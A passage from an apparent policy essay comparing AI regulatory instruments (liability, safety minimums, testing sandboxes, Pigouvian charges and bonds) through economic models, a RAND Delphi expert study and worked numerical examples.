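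Weitzman's rule also concerns uncertainty about costs, but in AI policy the benefits of safety are more uncertain. If testing cost what the regulator expected but was worth twice as much as it believed, developers would do ten units under either instrument, and both would fall short by the same amount.

Baldursson and colleagues (2004) note that Weitzman's model was static. A regulator can raise a charge that proves too low, but it cannot recall a model once the developer has published its weights.

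### Regulation alongside liability

In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell's case for combining regulation with liability depends partly on the possibility that firms will escape lawsuits or be unable to pay damages.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give a different reason, which applies even to a firm that can pay for all the harm it does. Under negligence, the firm does not know exactly how much care a court will demand. In their 1987 working paper, the firm chooses its level of care, x, to minimise

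C(x) + A(x) · R(x)

where C is the cost of care, A is the expected harm and R is the chance that a court would find the care inadequate. Extra care lowers both A and R.

A very vague legal standard makes R fall slowly as care rises, so the firm takes too little care. If the firm knows the standard almost exactly, a little extra care removes nearly all its liability, so it may take too much care. In the following invented example, society does best if the firm spends $2 billion on care, because that minimizes the sum of spending on care and expected harm.

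| Spending on care | Expected harm | Chance of liability, vague standard | Firm's expected cost | Chance of liability, clearer standard | Firm's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 billion | 55% | $3.75 billion | 100% | $6 billion |
| $2 billion | $3.6 billion | 50% | $3.8 billion | 50% | $3.8 billion |
| $3 billion | $3.2 billion | 45% | $4.44 billion | 0% | $3 billion |

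The firm spends $1 billion under the vague standard and $3 billion under the clearer one.

Now suppose a regulator requires firms to spend at least $1 billion on care. The firm facing the vague standard already spends that much. But Kolstad and colleagues assume that the firm will no longer expect any court to accept less than the legal minimum. Its chance of liability rises to 100% if it spends $1 billion, 91% at $2 billion and 82% at $3 billion. Its expected costs at those three levels become $6 billion, $5.27 billion and $5.62 billion, so it now spends $2 billion, the amount that is best for society.

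The regulator should therefore usually set the minimum below the level of care it wants, as long as liability also works. For a firm that already takes too much care, a minimum can only increase the excess. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the article, call the case for adding regulation to negligence a conjecture and set out to complete the argument.

If no lawsuit could succeed, the minimum has to equal the full level of care. Kolstad and colleagues suggest that this may apply to harms so new that people merely suspect they could be catastrophic. A licensing authority might therefore require somewhat less than full protection against ordinary fraud, where lawsuits add pressure, but full protection against a biological attack. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* reaches the related conclusion that the best policy may use both liability and regulation for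 accidents that kill or seriously injure people, since compensation is then only partial.

The argument also requires that a firm can meet the regulatory minimum and still lose in court. If a legislature made a safety certificate a complete defence, the firm would have no reason to exceed the minimum, and the regulator would have to raise it.

### How one model changed its answer

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, present a model that they have since revised substantially. In the 2023 version, a developer decides how novel to make an AI system. Novelty makes the system more useful but its effects on other people harder to predict. The developer can first release the system to a few users, which reveals exactly how much harm it does, and then either release it to everyone or withdraw it.

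Even if the regulator decides whether a system needs a test and whether the developer may release it afterwards, the developer still builds a system that is too novel, because it collects the revenue from any system that passes and bears only a small part of the remaining harm. Compulsory testing alone also fails, because a developer that pays nothing for harm will release some systems it should withdraw.

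In this model, full liability would solve the problem. If the developer can pay no more than its revenue, liability still leads it to make the right decision about final release, but not about novelty or testing. Adding compulsory testing corrects this whenever testing is worthwhile. If immediate release would have been better, the loss from requiring a test is small as long as the test is short compared with the time the system is in use.

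The limit on payment has so little effect because the test removes all uncertainty. A developer that knows the harm will exceed its revenue would lose everything it earned, so it withdraws the system. A catastrophe would rarely be so predictable. Suppose a system would earn $8 billion and still has a 2% chance of causing $500 billion in harm after testing. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $0.16 billion (2% of $8 billion), so it releases the system.

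In the May version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume that some uncertainty remains after a test. They also take the system as given, so the developer no longer chooses its novelty. In their model, developers can be more optimistic than the regulator without revealing their beliefs.

| | November 2023 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer chooses | Novelty, testing and release | Testing and release |
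| What a successful test reveals | The exact harm | Part of the answer |
| Beliefs about the risk | Shared | The developer is more optimistic, and its beliefs are private |
| Result of full liability | The social optimum | Too much release |
| Result when the regulator controls testing and release | Systems that are too novel | The social optimum |

The 2026 version mainly examines Pigouvian taxes, which are charges equal to the harm an activity does to others. Suppose releasing a system is worth $5 billion to its developer, and the regulator expects it to do $8 billion of harm while the developer expects only $3 billion. If the developer has to pay for the harm afterwards, it expects to pay $3 billion, so it releases the system. It would not release the system if it had to pay $8 billion in advance.

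Advance charges work less well for controlling the size of the test. An optimistic developer expects good results and a profitable release, so it tests the system on too many people. The regulator could correct this with a charge that depended on the developer's beliefs, but developers would then pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A uniform charge leads to the right test size only for the average developer.

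Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage rule. The regulator either allows immediate release or sets a maximum number of test users, in what they call a sandbox. After the test, it permits full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. Every developer in the model wants at least as many test users as the regulator allows, so all of them choose the maximum. The regulator therefore does not need to know what they believe. This result already appears in the March 2025 version.

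The regulator still has to balance the harm from a test against the information it provides. In the model, a test with µ users produces useful information with probability (µ/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that guarantees useful information and α measures how effective testing is. If κ is 1 million and α is 0.5, a test with 10,000 users has a 10% chance of producing useful information, and one with 250,000 has a 50% chance.

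The two-stage rule also works when developers can pay no more than their revenue. Under that limit, liability after the event leads developers to release too much, even if they and the regulator share the same beliefs. The limit did not distort the final release in the 2023 model, because no uncertainty remained by then.

### Is the two-stage rule an exception?

In the 2026 model, the two-stage rule outperforms any uniform tax per user, and Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that it can strictly dominate Pigouvian taxes. But almost the same rule failed in the 2023 model, where the developer could choose what to build. The 2026 result holds for a system that already exists, whereas frontier developers are still choosing what to train next.

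A more complicated tax can also match the rule. Under the version described in an appendix, a developer that departs from the approved number of users owes the regulator all of its revenue, and more than that during the test stage. This closely resembles a safety bond that a developer forfeits for breaking a rule, though posting a bond in advance would also ensure that the developer could pay.

The two-stage rule combines a licence, an evaluation and a deployment limit, so its success is not evidence that a licence would work without the other two.

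Other assumptions matter for catastrophic risk. The model has one developer and no rivals. In the model, the harm from a test is proportional to the number of users, yet the main AI model behind the Hugging Face attack was still unreleased. If a release cannot be reversed, the two-stage rule becomes a choice between permission and prohibition.

Guerreiro and colleagues also judge every outcome by society's beliefs about risk, which their regulator shares. If the optimistic developer in the earlier example were right, the regulator would block a system worth $5 billion to prevent $3 billion of harm, and society would lose $2 billion.

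They do not claim that the rule is best everywhere. In their view, liability after the event works well when developers know much more than regulators, both largely agree about the risk, and courts can enforce payment. Testing and approval become more attractive as disagreement grows and as harm becomes harder to prove or pay for. They also cite a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which taxes paid in advance do reach the social optimum.

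### What experts expected in early 2025

Expert opinion does not settle the ranking either. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a study for the research institute RAND, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US-based experts to assess 11 categories of legal and policy measures. Using the Delphi method, they put similar questions to the experts in three rounds in January and February 2025 and let them revise their answers after seeing the group's.

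The experts were not very optimistic about any of the categories. They were unsure whether most were desirable or feasible, and by the end they had become more doubtful that most were feasible. They rated incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards as the two most promising. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on actors as the least promising.

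This is almost the opposite of the 2026 model's conclusion, but the two address different questions. Guerreiro and colleagues assume a regulator that can enforce its rules. The RAND experts also considered whether governments would adopt such measures, and thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years. A low rating for mandatory audits may therefore reflect doubt that Congress would require them as much as doubt that they would work.

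No comprehensive federal law had passed by early December 2026, which is consistent with that forecast so far. But Illinois adopted mandatory annual audits in July, and the experts answered well before the incidents of 2026. With only 24 participants, the study is also more a record of informed opinion at one moment than a measurement of how well each instrument works.

A larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), reports the views of 272 international experts in late 2025. They rated 24 risks and who was responsible for addressing them, but did not rate policies that might reduce those risks.

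### How instruments help or obstruct one another

Some instruments achieve more together than separately. *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) describes how aviation turns one operator's failure into mandatory changes for all the others. This takes both a system for sharing reports and an authority that can order changes. California has only the reports, whereas a licensing regulator could require every operator to fix a shared fault as a condition of its licence.

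A charge on developers could also improve evaluation by paying for evaluators whom the regulator chooses, even if the charge is too small to change what developers do. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that taxes should complement other AI rules and could fund government oversight. They add that Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority, avoiding a Senate filibuster, though the president could still veto them. They also warn that companies may move abroad and that officials may struggle to measure what they want to tax.

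Combining instruments can also waste money. By the earlier figures, a $10 billion bond costs $0.8 billion a year, and $150 billion of extra capital costs $12 billion a year. Making a developer pay for both is hard to justify if a licensing regulator can already stop a release it is worried about. Tan's pairing of a smaller bond with a shared prize is more economical.

A bond needs a test to decide when the developer forfeits it, so a bad test weakens even a large bond. Suppose a developer loses a $10 billion bond if a later evaluation finds that its released model is dangerous. If the evaluation catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones, the developer expects to lose $8 billion by releasing a dangerous model and $1 billion by releasing a safe one. Choosing the safe model reduces its expected loss by $7 billion. If the evaluation catches only 40% of dangerous models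 and still fails 10% of safe ones, that reduction falls to $3 billion. Better testing can therefore strengthen a bond as much as a larger deposit would.

A bond, like a fine, can discourage developers from reporting incidents, but with more money at stake. Suppose a developer loses its $10 billion bond whenever the regulator learns of a serious incident, and a concealed incident has a 20% chance of coming to light. The developer would lose $10 billion by reporting the incident, compared with an expected $2 billion by concealing it.

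As with fines, the regulator could reverse this incentive by letting developers that report a violation promptly keep their bonds, unless they broke the rule deliberately. Without that exception, a developer could release a model without permission, report the violation the next day and keep both its bond and the profit.
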